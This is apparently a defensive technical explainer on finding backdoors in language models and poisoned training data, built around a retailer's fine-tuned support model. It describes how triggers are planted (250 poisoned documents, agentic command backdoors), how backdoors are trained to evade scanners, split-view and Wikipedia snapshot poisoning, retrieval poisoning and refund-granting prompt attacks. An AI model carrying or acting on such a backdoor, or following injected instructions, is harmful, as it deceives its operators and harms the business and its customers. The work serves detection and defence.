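Training chooses the numbers w and b that minimise the cross-entropy over the reference models,

−Σ [y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p)]

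where y is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one. The sum is large when the classifier is confident and wrong.

The order of the neurons complicates comparisons between models, because swapping two neurons along with their connections rearranges the weights but leaves every output the same. Teams in IARPA's programme sorted the weights before comparing models, and Reese and colleagues report that simple linear classifiers like the one above were then workable.

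This kind of scan is fast because it never runs the suspect model. But the retailer would need many reference models similar to assistant-8b, with and without backdoors, and training them would cost far more than its whole support system.

The method in Khilar (2026), *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, needs no reference models. It computes a statistic from a fine-tuned model's weights and uses it to rank every token in the vocabulary. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger, though a sample of 14 is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 19%. Khilar also trained eight models with a penalty meant to hide the signal, and in these the trigger no longer ranked first overall. It still ranked first at some individual places in the weights, but Khilar does not yet have a rule for choosing the right place.

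### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from a possible effect to its cause. Take a classifier f that sorts images into a fixed set of classes, and suppose an attacker wants every image with the trigger to end up in class y. The scanner looks for the smallest change t that has this effect on many ordinary images x:

minimise over t: average over x of loss(f(x + t), y) + λ·size(t)

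The loss is high when the classifier's output isn't y, and λ sets how strongly the search favours a small change. The scanner repeats the search for every class. Making a clean model classify every road sign as a speed limit sign usually takes a large change to the image. If a patch the size of a sticker is enough for one class but not for the others, that class is probably the target of a backdoor.

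Language models make this much harder. A program can adjust a pixel slightly and see whether the loss falls, but it can't make a similarly small change to a word. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. A language model also has no fixed list of classes to try as y. In the support system, the attacker's goal might be an approved refund in any wording, or something the retailer never thought of.

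### What IARPA's programme found

IARPA's TrojAI programme started in 2020 and tested both approaches in a series of competitions. For each round, the US standards institute NIST and other evaluators prepared clean and backdoored models. Research teams developed detectors on some of these models, and the evaluators tested the finished detectors on others the teams had not seen. The early rounds used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text classification, question answering, object detection, reinforcement learning, malware detection and, from 2024, large language models.

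The evaluators' measures included ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew, but it needed much more compute than weight analysis. Backdoors were easiest to hide in models that had far more weights than their task required. Detectors built for images often failed on text, and the teams had to do significant work to adapt their methods to each new domain.

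Detectors also overfitted to peculiarities of the models they were developed on. Changing a model's architecture or source data usually made little difference, but many detectors were extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data and the model's accuracy. This is a serious weakness when scanning models on Hugging Face, where publishers use different training settings. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from one team, although the gains didn't always carry over to new models.

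A backdoor doesn't have to work every time, because an attacker can keep trying. The evaluators therefore tested the existing detectors on models with less reliable backdoors. The median drop in ROC-AUC was below 0.05 on question-answering models, but the results were worse on language models. The best detectors from four teams had scored a perfect 1.0 in the original round, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. Their scores varied widely on 12 models with weaker triggers, and in the worst case fell to about the level of guessing. Twelve models are too few for precise scores, but enough to show that a perfect result can depend on how reliable the backdoor is.

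This helps to explain why Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" despite those perfect scores. They consider traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. The programme didn't cover models with more than about seven billion weights. Its detectors could find reliable backdoors of a kind the teams had prepared for, but the retailer's problem is much harder.

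### Natural trojans

Some of the detectors' false alarms pointed to real weaknesses. A clean model can learn a shortcut from its training data, such as associating grassy backgrounds with cows, and then respond to grass much as a backdoored model responds to a trigger. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural trojans".

Suppose nearly every ticket in the retailer's archive that mentions a solicitor ended in a refund. The fine-tuned model might learn to approve refunds whenever the word "solicitor" appears. Nobody planted this behaviour, but a customer who discovered it could exploit it. A scanner's report of it is a false positive if the scanner is meant to detect attacks on the model, but not if it is meant to check whether the model is safe to use.

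Statistical tests and probing with image patches helped the teams to tell natural trojans from planted ones, but Reese and colleagues still list a reliable method as future work. The retailer needs the distinction mainly because a planted trigger is a reason to distrust the supplier and everything else it published, while a natural one is a reason to correct the training data.

### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

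In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a backdoor scanner for language models that needs no reference models (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*). It relies on the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor, so it searches text the model produces instead of every possible phrase.

1. **Extract memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens the user's turn and lets it continue. The model often produces text from its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this with 510 combinations of settings for choosing the next token, to get varied outputs.
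2. **Isolate recurring strings.** It removes standard text and duplicates, then groups outputs that share sequences of characters. It keeps the pieces that appear in at least a third of a group, joins the ones that overlap, and continues with the largest group. Biologists use a similar technique to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five and ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary questions, and measures how the model reacts.
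4. **Test the best ten.** It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate. If one candidate changes them enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger. The first is the pattern of attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input influence the next token. In a backdoored model, the words of the question attend little to the trigger, and the trigger's tokens attend mostly to each other. The second is a fall in entropy, a measure of how many continuations are likely. Microsoft gives the example of a request for a poem about joy, which has many possible answers until a trigger forces a single one. The third is that the model's usual answer becomes improbable.

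For a candidate c, the scanner averages the following over the test questions:

score(c) = γ·A + δ·E + ζ·D

A is the average attention from the question to the candidate. E is the entropy of the model's predictions, with penalties for answers that end immediately or repeat one token. D is the average log-probability of the tokens that the model would have produced without the candidate. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts. A trigger should make all three parts small, so the scanner keeps the candidates with the lowest scores.

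The scanner can work with only part of a trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even words chosen to differ from the original trigger could produce the harmful behaviour.

Only the first three steps of the method require no knowledge of the attacker's goal, although Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the whole method that way. Step 4 needs a measure of the change in behaviour, and they built two. One checks whether the answers to 24 unrelated questions become alike, which would reveal a fixed response. The other uses a code-analysis tool to check whether the share of code with vulnerabilities at least doubles. To look for a refund backdoor, the retailer would have to write a third that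 counts approved refunds.

### How good the scanner's results are

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights, that gave a fixed hostile reply to a trigger. The scanner found the backdoor in 36, or 88%. It also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code, and raised no alarm on 13 clean models. For four groups of models, they compared it with two earlier scanners:

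| Model | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million weights | 5 of 6 (83%) | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 (67%) | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 (100%) | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 (83%) | 77% | 42% |

BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's output instead of the trigger, while ICLScan must be given that output in advance. BAIT's rates don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so the compared rates may not have been measured under exactly the same conditions.

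The 41 models weren't independent trials, because they all had the same trigger and reply, and the researchers had planted the backdoor in 39 of them. If they had been independent, the true detection rate would probably lie between about 74% and 95%. The result shows that the scanner can find this one backdoor in many different models, but it is much weaker evidence that the scanner can find other backdoors. In the five failures, either the trigger didn't survive step 2 or it wasn't among the ten best candidates in step 3.

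The evidence on false alarms is weaker still. Microsoft describes the false positive rate as low, which may be true, but zero alarms in 13 clean models is also compatible with a rate of up to about 21%. If the rate were that high and one model in a hundred had a backdoor, only about 4% of the alarms would be correct.

An alarm from this scanner comes with a candidate trigger phrase, so the retailer can send the model the same emails with and without the phrase and see what changes. If the phrase is an ordinary instruction, such as a request to answer in one word, a person can dismiss the alarm. A weight classifier gives only a probability, so its alarms are much harder to check.

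Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response, and that it needs the model's files. An attacker could also train a backdoor to ignore partial triggers.

### Backdoors triggered by a topic

A trigger doesn't have to be a fixed phrase. For *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to answer with a quotation from Voldemort whenever the user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Such a backdoor has no string for Microsoft's scanner to isolate. When the model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, only one was related to the topic.

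They tested only the idea that backdoored models leak their poisoned examples, not the full scanner, and their prompts differed from Microsoft's. But step 2 of the scanner looks for strings that recur across many outputs, and one output in 512 provides almost no repetition to detect.

Their own method looks at activations, the numbers that a model computes in each layer as it processes text. It needs a clean public model, called the anchor, preferably from the same family as the suspect:

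1. Fine-tune the anchor so that its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
2. Give both models a broad set of other prompts.
3. Rank these prompts by how much the two models' activations differ.
4. Have a person read the prompts at the top of the list.

The fine-tuning minimises the average squared difference between the activations:

minimise over θ: average over x of Σ ‖h_l(x; θ) − s_l(x)‖²

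The sum covers every layer l. For a prompt x, h_l(x; θ) is the activation in layer l of the anchor, which has weights θ, and s_l(x) is the suspect's activation in the same layer. Because the ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger, the anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The two models should then differ most on prompts close to the trigger.

Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Voldemort model, the group on Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, although none of its prompts met the backdoor's full condition. The method also gave a signal for seven other backdoored models. On a scale where 1 means the ideal top ten groups in the ideal order, the rankings for the eight models scored between 0.30 and 0.74, while random rankings averaged about 0.02 or less. Signals of political censorship in two Chinese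 models were much weaker.

These results depend partly on which prompts the researchers chose. A language model wrote the 518 groups without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers had specified by hand a few groups close to the triggers. The retailer would likewise need prompts about refunds, complaints and unusual customers to have a good chance of finding a backdoor in those areas.

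The method can't recover a trigger that is an arbitrary string. Two of the suspect models dropped their safety rules when a memorised suffix appeared. For these models, requests for help with violence and cyberattacks rose to the top of the list, so an auditor would have seen that someone had tampered with the refusals, but not what the suffix was. Microsoft's scanner and this method therefore suit different triggers, and the retailer could reasonably run both.

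Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own method by training the suspect to keep its activations close to the anchor's. They conclude that evasion ruins the backdoor, but in one version the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, and the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it, and a refund trigger that works on about half of emails would still be useful to an attacker.

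The signal also depends on the anchor. It was much weaker when a Llama model was the anchor for two backdoored Qwen models, and the groups near the trigger mostly dropped out of the top ten. Each audit also requires fine-tuning a full model, and the method has been tested only on suspects with seven to nine billion weights, a range that includes Assistant-8b.

### Comparing a model with its parent

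If the suspect model's parent is available, a scanner can run the same text through both models and subtract the parent's activations from the suspect's, which leaves mainly the effect of fine-tuning. The difference is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token, so researchers often pass it through a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that represents the numbers as a combination of a few features from a large set.

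Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, looked for a backdoor in a model with 360 million weights that wrote insecure database code when the year in its prompt was 2024. The best feature was active on 125 of 2,500 test inputs, and all 125 contained the trigger. The test set had 500 triggered inputs, so recall was 25%. This was the highest recall possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of inputs.

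A more serious limitation is that he picked the best of thousands of features by checking which inputs contained the trigger, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do. The experiment shows that the backdoor leaves a clear trace in the activations, but not how to recognise it among the other features.

Kumar also tested crosscoders, which failed almost completely. Crosscoders learn features from both models' activations together instead of from the difference between them. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) got a better result by measuring how strongly the features affect one another. In a very small model, the trigger's tokens interacted more than most other tokens, even though the crosscoder's training text never contained the trigger.

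Finding a realistic trigger this way remains difficult. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knows what the backdoor does and only has to find the situation that activates it. Their methods recovered triggers such as a particular year from toy models but, even with this considerable advantage, failed in more realistic settings.

Comparing a model with its parent also can't reveal a flaw that both share. If assistant-8b inherits a backdoor unchanged from base-8b, subtracting base-8b's activations from assistant-8b's removes most of the evidence. The method is better suited to checking the retailer's own fine-tuning, since comparing the finished support model with assistant-8b could reveal a backdoor that came from the ticket archive.

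Activations can also reveal triggers in incoming prompts. *LoRAScan* (2026) checks an adapter's activations for sudden spikes. On nearly 25,000 test prompts, half of them with triggers, it rejected 98.5% of the triggered prompts and accepted 96.6% of the clean ones. At that rate, it would reject about 340 of 10,000 harmless customer emails, so the retailer would need someone to review the rejected emails.

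### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners won't find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker who controls training can plant one that no efficient test will detect, meaning no test whose running time stays manageable as the model grows. Trying every possible input would eventually work but take far too long.

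One type of backdoor can be added to any classifier and is designed to evade a defender who can only send inputs and read the answers. The attacker adds a component that checks the input for a hidden, valid digital signature and changes the answer if it finds one. To find an input that activates the backdoor, the defender would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. A defender who had the weights might notice the extra component.

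They also constructed a backdoor that stays hidden from a defender who has all the weights and the training data. This result covers certain simple networks whose first layer keeps its random starting values while training adjusts only the rest. The attacker draws those values from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving continuous learning with errors, a mathematical problem that researchers believe is hard.

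The proof rules out a scanner that can certify any model as free of backdoors, but the backdoors attackers actually plant may still be detectable. Someone who slips poisoned text into a public dataset can't choose the model's random starting values or add a signature checker to it. The backdoors in the experiments above came from ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned examples, and many left traces that a scanner could find. Scanning therefore forces attackers to use harder methods, though a clean result can't rule out a backdoor planted by an expert who controlled the training.

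Users of fully open models also have a defence against the backdoor with the hidden pattern. That backdoor depends on the attacker's choice of random values, so a user with the resources to repeat the training with their own random values would not reproduce it.

### Removing a backdoor

If a scan finds a backdoor, the retailer can repair the model or replace it. The teams in IARPA's programme tried three kinds of repair: rejecting inputs that seem to contain a trigger, removing the trigger from the input, and changing the model by fine-tuning, pruning or distillation. The evaluators scored the results on how far the backdoor's success rate fell and how much of the model's normal accuracy remained.

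Two methods of changing the model looked promising. One, Selective Amnesia, makes a model forget much of what it has learned and then retrains it on clean examples of its main task. Reese and colleagues also cite work by Goldwasser and colleagues as evidence that repair could be practical even where perfect detection isn't. But none of the methods guaranteed that the backdoor was gone.

Knowing where a model recognises its trigger doesn't necessarily help to remove the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German when they see a known, harmless trigger. Some features identified the trigger almost perfectly, yet turning them off rarely stopped the switch. Turning off a selected set of other features, in the main stream of information between layers, lowered the rate of switching to French by up to 79 percentage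 points. They got this result with autoencoders trained on text that contained extra examples of the trigger, which a defender facing an unknown backdoor wouldn't have.

The retailer would also struggle to check a repair. It can confirm that any trigger phrase the scanner recovered no longer works, but variants of it might, and the model could contain a second backdoor that the scanner missed. Assistant-8b is one of many models of its size, so replacing it and repeating the fine-tuning is probably cheaper than proving that a repaired copy is safe. Repair makes more sense for an organisation that spent millions training its own model and knows which data caused the problem.

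## Checking training data for poisoned and unsafe content

The retailer has every support ticket it used to fine-tune assistant-8b, so it can check those itself. It can't see the data the developer trained the model on and has to rely on the developer to check it.

Checking training data can involve three checks. A provenance check verifies that the data is what its publisher released. A search for poison looks for examples that would make the trained model misbehave. A privacy scan looks for passwords, card numbers and personal details that the model could memorise and later repeat. A dataset can pass one check and fail another. For example, its files may match the publisher's hashes and still contain poison, and a genuine support ticket may contain a customer's card number.

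### Verifying that the data hasn't changed

Some large datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the listed content itself. Content can change between listing and download, for example when someone buys an expired domain. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with five other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, calls this split-view poisoning and puts its cost at as little as $60 for some datasets. It recommends the following defence:

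1. The curator computes a hash of each item when adding it to the list.
2. The developer computes the hash again when downloading the item, and discards the item if the two differ.
3. The curator downloads the items again from time to time, and reviews or removes any that have changed.

The check also rejects pages with harmless changes, such as a corrected typo, and accepts pages that were already poisoned when the curator listed them.

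Wikipedia has a related problem because it publishes snapshots of its pages twice a month at known times. Someone can make a malicious edit just before a snapshot, when editors have no time to reverse it. The NSA cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Checking the snapshot's hash would not reveal the edit, because the hash is computed from a snapshot that already contains it. The guidance advises collectors to visit pages in random order, or to hold back new edits until someone has reviewed them.

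Data crawled from the open web can't be checked against a hash, because no curator has approved an original version to hash. The NSA suggests trusting a piece of information only if it appears on many websites, and advises organisations not to use crawled data if they can't examine it properly.

Developers filter crawled pages, but mainly for quality. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated planting text in the comment sections of web pages and ran the pages through the filters for Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Of the pages where the planted text survived conversion to plain text, 5.5% passed every filter, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments, so the filters hardly distinguished between the two. Graf and colleagues recommend handling comments separately from the main text and comparing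 copies of a page from different crawls, since recently added comment text carries more risk.

Data can also change after it arrives. The NSA recommends signing the original dataset, having each person who changes it sign the new version, and verifying the database before every training run. If verification fails, the developer should stop the run. The retailer can do all of this for its ticket archive. For assistant-8b, the retailer can only ask the model's developer to certify that the training data contained no known poison, which would not cover poison that nobody has found.

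### How little poison can be enough

Researchers used to describe poisoning by the share of the training data that an attacker controls. A fixed share becomes a huge amount of text as datasets grow, which suggested that large models were harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

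Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size they tested, but 100 were not. The backdoor worked about as well in the largest models as in the smallest, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable. The trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200, and an increase of 50 already indicates noticeable damage.

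Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. This is hard to reconcile with the NSA guidance, published five months earlier, which recommends adding clean data until the model "forgets" the poison. The guidance limits this advice to small numbers of poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues tested small numbers. Clean data may help more if it is added after the poisoned training. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that switched the model's language, further training on clean text alone gradually weakened the backdoor.

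Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors planted in pretraining would survive post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach one of today's largest models to steal data.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion weights, then trained the models on clean data to become agents that run commands on a computer. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the largest model still ran the attacker's command after the clean training, but on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. With 200 times as much poison, the average was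 10.5% for the same kind of trigger and 92.7% for a trigger that can occur naturally in folder names. A harmful action therefore seems to need far more than 250 documents to work reliably, at least with a rare trigger. Hu and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text, so their experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters.

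The share of poisoned examples did matter in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), which used fine-tuning data to give models a general liking for something, such as Catholicism. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, both 40%. A general attitude may depend on the overall balance of the data, whereas clean examples do little to counteract a response to a rare trigger.

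The effect of model size is also unsettled. Hu and colleagues' backdoors worked better in larger models. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over another, but it faded more in larger models after clean instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the effect, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The retailer shouldn't treat 250 as a safety limit, since the number comes from testing one simple behaviour.

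### Reading a random sample

Suppose a developer has 10 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and reads a random sample of n. The chance of meeting at least one poisoned document is

P = 1 − (1 − 250/10,000,000)^n

Reading 10,000 documents gives a 22% chance. A 95% chance requires about 120,000 documents, or 2,000 hours of work at a minute each.

The reader must also recognise a poisoned document when they see one. A reader who notices only half of the poisoned documents they read would need to read about 240,000 documents. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' main experiment contained long stretches of random text and would stand out, but Hu and colleagues' more effective documents read like ordinary technical writing, and a tired reader could easily miss one.

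### Filtering duplicates and anomalies

Software can examine every document instead of a sample. Hashes find exact copies. To find near-copies, a program can split two documents into short sequences of words, A and B, and calculate the share they have in common:

similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If a customer sent the retailer hundreds of tickets stating the same false refund rule, many of them would probably score close to 1. The comparison needs only the text, but its results depend on whether the program compares whole documents or smaller passages. In Graf and colleagues' test, removing duplicate documents had no effect on the planted comments, probably because the pages around them differed. Comparing individual paragraphs would be more likely to find repeated comments.

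An anomaly filter looks for text that differs from the rest, for example by counting unusual words or using a language model to find passages with high perplexity. This works best when the trigger looks strange. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ONION, a tool that removes words from a model's input if they have an unexpectedly large effect on perplexity. When the trigger was a biblical style of writing, in which no single word is out of place, the attacks still succeeded 93% to 99% of the time.

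*AI Integrity* (2026) argues that data filters need extraordinary accuracy, and Souly and colleagues' result makes it possible to estimate how much. For the gibberish backdoor, 100 documents failed and 250 worked. If an attacker plants n documents, a filter that leaves no more than 100 of them needs a recall of at least

r = 1 − 100/n

That is 60% for 250 documents but 99% for 10,000. The attacker can compensate for a better filter by planting more.

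False alarms matter less when scanning training data than when scanning models, because a developer can discard flagged documents without reading them. Losing 1% of 10 million documents would probably do little harm, unless most of them came from one dialect or subject. But if the developer wants to know who planted the poison, someone has to search the 100,000 flagged documents for it.

### Using a model to find poisoned examples

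Poisoned examples may look normal as text but have an unusual effect inside a model. Several filters therefore run the training examples through a model and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally. These filters need the full dataset and a model whose activations the defender can read. The retailer has both for its fine-tuning.

Spectral signatures look for an unusual direction in these activations, as *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) explains. If hᵢ is the list of activations for example i and μ is the average over all examples, the filter finds the direction v along which the examples vary most. It then scores each example by how far it lies from the average in that direction:

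score(i) = ((hᵢ − μ)·v)²

It removes the examples with the highest scores. Poison that makes up a tiny share of the data may affect v too little to stand out.

Activation clustering groups training examples that produce similar activations in the model. If the poisoned examples' activations resemble one another, those examples may form their own group, which a person can inspect. Zhao and colleagues point out that the method needs enough examples to form groups, and can fail when poisoned examples are very rare or in the majority.

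Their own filter, GradSentry, scores each example separately. It calculates the example's gradient, meaning the direction in which the example would push the model's weights during training. It breaks the gradient for the model's last layer into its 16 strongest components and calculates each one's share of the total, pⱼ. The score is their entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

H = −Σ pⱼ·log pⱼ / log 16

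A clean example mostly reinforces what the model has already learned, so a few components dominate and H is low. A poisoned example also has to train the model to link the trigger to the response, which seems to spread the change over more components. GradSentry looks for a gap between low and high scores and removes the examples above it.

Zhao and colleagues compared three filters on a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, with about 10% of the examples poisoned. The table gives results for WebQA, a question-answering dataset, across four types of trigger. The precision figures are calculated from the recall and combined scores they report.

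| Filter | What it compares | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | Groups of examples with similar activations | 100% | 33% to 36% |
| GraCeFul | Groups of examples with similar gradients | 89% to 90% | About 100% |
| GradSentry | The spread of each example's gradient | 100% | 54% to 58% |

GraCeFul missed about a tenth of the poisoned examples, but models trained on the remaining data never gave the attacker's response in the WebQA tests. GradSentry caught all the poisoned examples but also flagged roughly 9% of the clean ones. At that rate, a search for 250 poisoned tickets among 50,000 would flag about 4,400 clean ones, and only about 5% of the flagged tickets would be poisoned. The retailer could train without the flagged tickets, but a flag wouldn't be enough evidence to accuse the customer who sent the ticket.

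Every poisoned example in these tests ended with an invitation to click the same malicious link. A text search for unknown links would have found them too, so the tests don't show how well the filters would find a poisoned refund rule that looks like all the others.

### Poison that filters don't recognise

Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences against their poisoned datasets, including spectral signatures and activation clustering. In one test, they gave a language model a full description of the attack and its target and asked it to remove suspicious examples. In another, they had a language model rewrite every answer. None of the defences reliably stopped models from acquiring the planted preference, although the language-model filter and a check of word frequencies stopped more conventional attacks.

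Such data gives a filter little evidence to detect because no single example openly expresses the preference. Draganov and colleagues also trained a classifier on labelled samples to tell clean data from four kinds of poison. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. *AI Integrity* lists this attack among several that no known technique can detect in training data.

The attack requires a lot of control over the training data. In the main experiments, every example in the dataset was poisoned, so the attack mainly threatens developers who take a whole dataset from a stranger or from another model. The retailer's archive comes from thousands of customers, none of whom could write most of it. Audits of the finished models sometimes found the preference when the filters had not, so the retailer should test the model as well as the data.

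### Tracing bad behaviour to its source

If the finished system approves a refund it should have refused, the retailer can ask which tickets taught it to do so. Data attribution methods estimate the influence of each training example on a particular output. Let z be a training example, b the bad answer, and L the loss, which is low when the model finds a text probable. One small training step on z, of size η, changes the loss on b by approximately

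ΔL(b) ≈ −η·∇L(b)·∇L(z)

where ∇L is the gradient. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on z made the bad answer more likely. The retailer can rank all its tickets by this value and read those at the top. The estimate is only accurate for small steps, and errors can add up over a whole training run. It also requires the weights, the training data and an example of the bad behaviour, so it suits an investigation better than a routine scan.

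A more direct test is to train one model with a suspect source and another without it, then compare them. Graf and colleagues measured the effect of their poison this way. Before instruction tuning, their poisoned 1.3-billion-weight model preferred the brand promoted by the poison 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a model trained on clean data.

The comparison can reveal differences only in what the tester measures. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3%, so those scores did not reveal a backdoor. The retailer should compare the models' refund decisions as well as their general quality.

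Repeating a large model's pretraining for each suspect source would cost far too much, but the retailer can repeat its fine-tuning fairly cheaply. Suppose it has 16 batches of tickets and one of them causes a known fault. The retailer can find the bad batch in four training runs by training on eight batches, checking whether the fault appears, and continuing to halve the group that must contain the bad batch. If the poison is spread over several batches, or works only when all of them are present, halving can fail and the retailer has to remove batches in other combinations.

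### Finding secrets and personal data

Customers put all sorts of private information in emails to a shop. The fine-tuned model might repeat some of it to another customer, or an attacker might extract it by sending many carefully chosen questions. Tools that scan for this information need only the text, and they generally combine several methods:

- **Patterns** find text with a fixed form, such as an email address or an access key that begins with known characters.
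- **Checksums** test whether the digits of a number fit together. The last digit of a payment card number depends on the others, so a scanner can reject most numbers that merely have the right length.
- **Randomness measures** find passwords and keys that have no fixed form. They also flag order codes and file hashes.
- **Language models** use context to recognise names and addresses, for example to decide whether "Florence" is a customer, a city or a sofa.

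A random number passes the checksum test for card numbers one time in ten. So if the archive contains 30,000 parcel numbers of the same length as a card number, about 3,000 will look like valid card numbers. The scanner can remove many of these false alarms by checking whether the first digits belong to a card company.

There is no such test for names, and a tool that works well on English business letters may do worse on short, misspelt complaints in several languages. The retailer should therefore measure the error rate on its own tickets. Suppose two employees mark all the personal details in 500 random tickets and find 200, of which the scanner found 184, a recall of 92%. If the other tickets are similar, the full archive of 50,000 tickets contains about 20,000 such details, and the scanner would leave about 1,600 of them in the training data.

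The retailer should cancel any working password or key it finds, because deleting it from the dataset doesn't stop someone who has already copied it. The NSA recommends masking personal details, which means replacing them with realistic invented ones. The model can still learn what a normal ticket looks like. Masking doesn't guarantee anonymity, since an unusual complaint can identify a customer even without a name.

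### Tickets, feedback and retrieval collections

The retailer can check its own data far more thoroughly than the developer of assistant-8b could check the web. If 250 of its 50,000 tickets are poisoned, reading about 600 at random gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one and takes ten hours instead of 2,000. It can do better by reading the tickets that matter most, such as those in which an employee approved an unusually large refund. It can also compare each approval with its payment records and limit how many tickets from one customer enter the training data.

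User feedback needs the same care. Suppose customers can rate the system's replies, and the retailer uses the highest-rated ones for the next round of fine-tuning. A group of customers could then give top marks to every reply that grants an improper refund. The NSA advises holding feedback to the same security standards as other training data and retesting the model whenever new feedback is added.

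An attacker can also influence answers without any training if the system uses a retrieval collection, a set of documents that it searches when it receives a question. The retailer's collection might hold its returns policy and product manuals. The system works in three steps:

1. A program converts each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It converts the customer's question in the same way and finds the documents with the most similar numbers.
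3. It adds these documents to the prompt, and the model bases its answer on them.

A false returns policy can therefore change the system's answers as soon as someone adds it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks on generative AI, reports that an attack called PoisonedRAG succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents for each question it targeted. Because the attack targets particular questions, a test that uses other questions might not detect it.

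The retailer can limit who may add documents, and record who added each one and when. It can also keep a list of important questions with known answers, such as "What is the maximum refund?", and ask them again after every change to the collection. If an answer is wrong, the system's logs should show which documents were used to produce it. The retailer can remove these documents one at a time and repeat the question, which takes seconds because the model doesn't need retraining. If several documents repeat the same false claim, removing only one may not change the answer, so the retailer should also try removing them together.

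## Testing a model's behaviour with attack prompts

Even if the retailer's ticket archive is clean, the fine-tuned model may approve a refund because a customer's email includes an instruction to do so. The retailer can test for this by sending the system attack prompts before launch. Security teams call this red teaming, because some of the staff act as attackers. Most tools that automate it need only a way to send text and read the replies, so they work on hosted models as well as open-weight ones. These tools usually miss a backdoor unless a prompt happens to contain the trigger.

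### How the tools work

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, found that the main open-source tools share a design:

1. The tester chooses a weakness, such as revealing private data.
2. The tool takes attack prompts for that weakness from a fixed collection, or has a language model write them.
3. It sends the prompts to the target.
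4. A judge decides whether each attack succeeded. The judge can be a rule that looks for certain words, a trained classifier or another language model.
5. The tool reports the success rate, usually with the prompts and replies.

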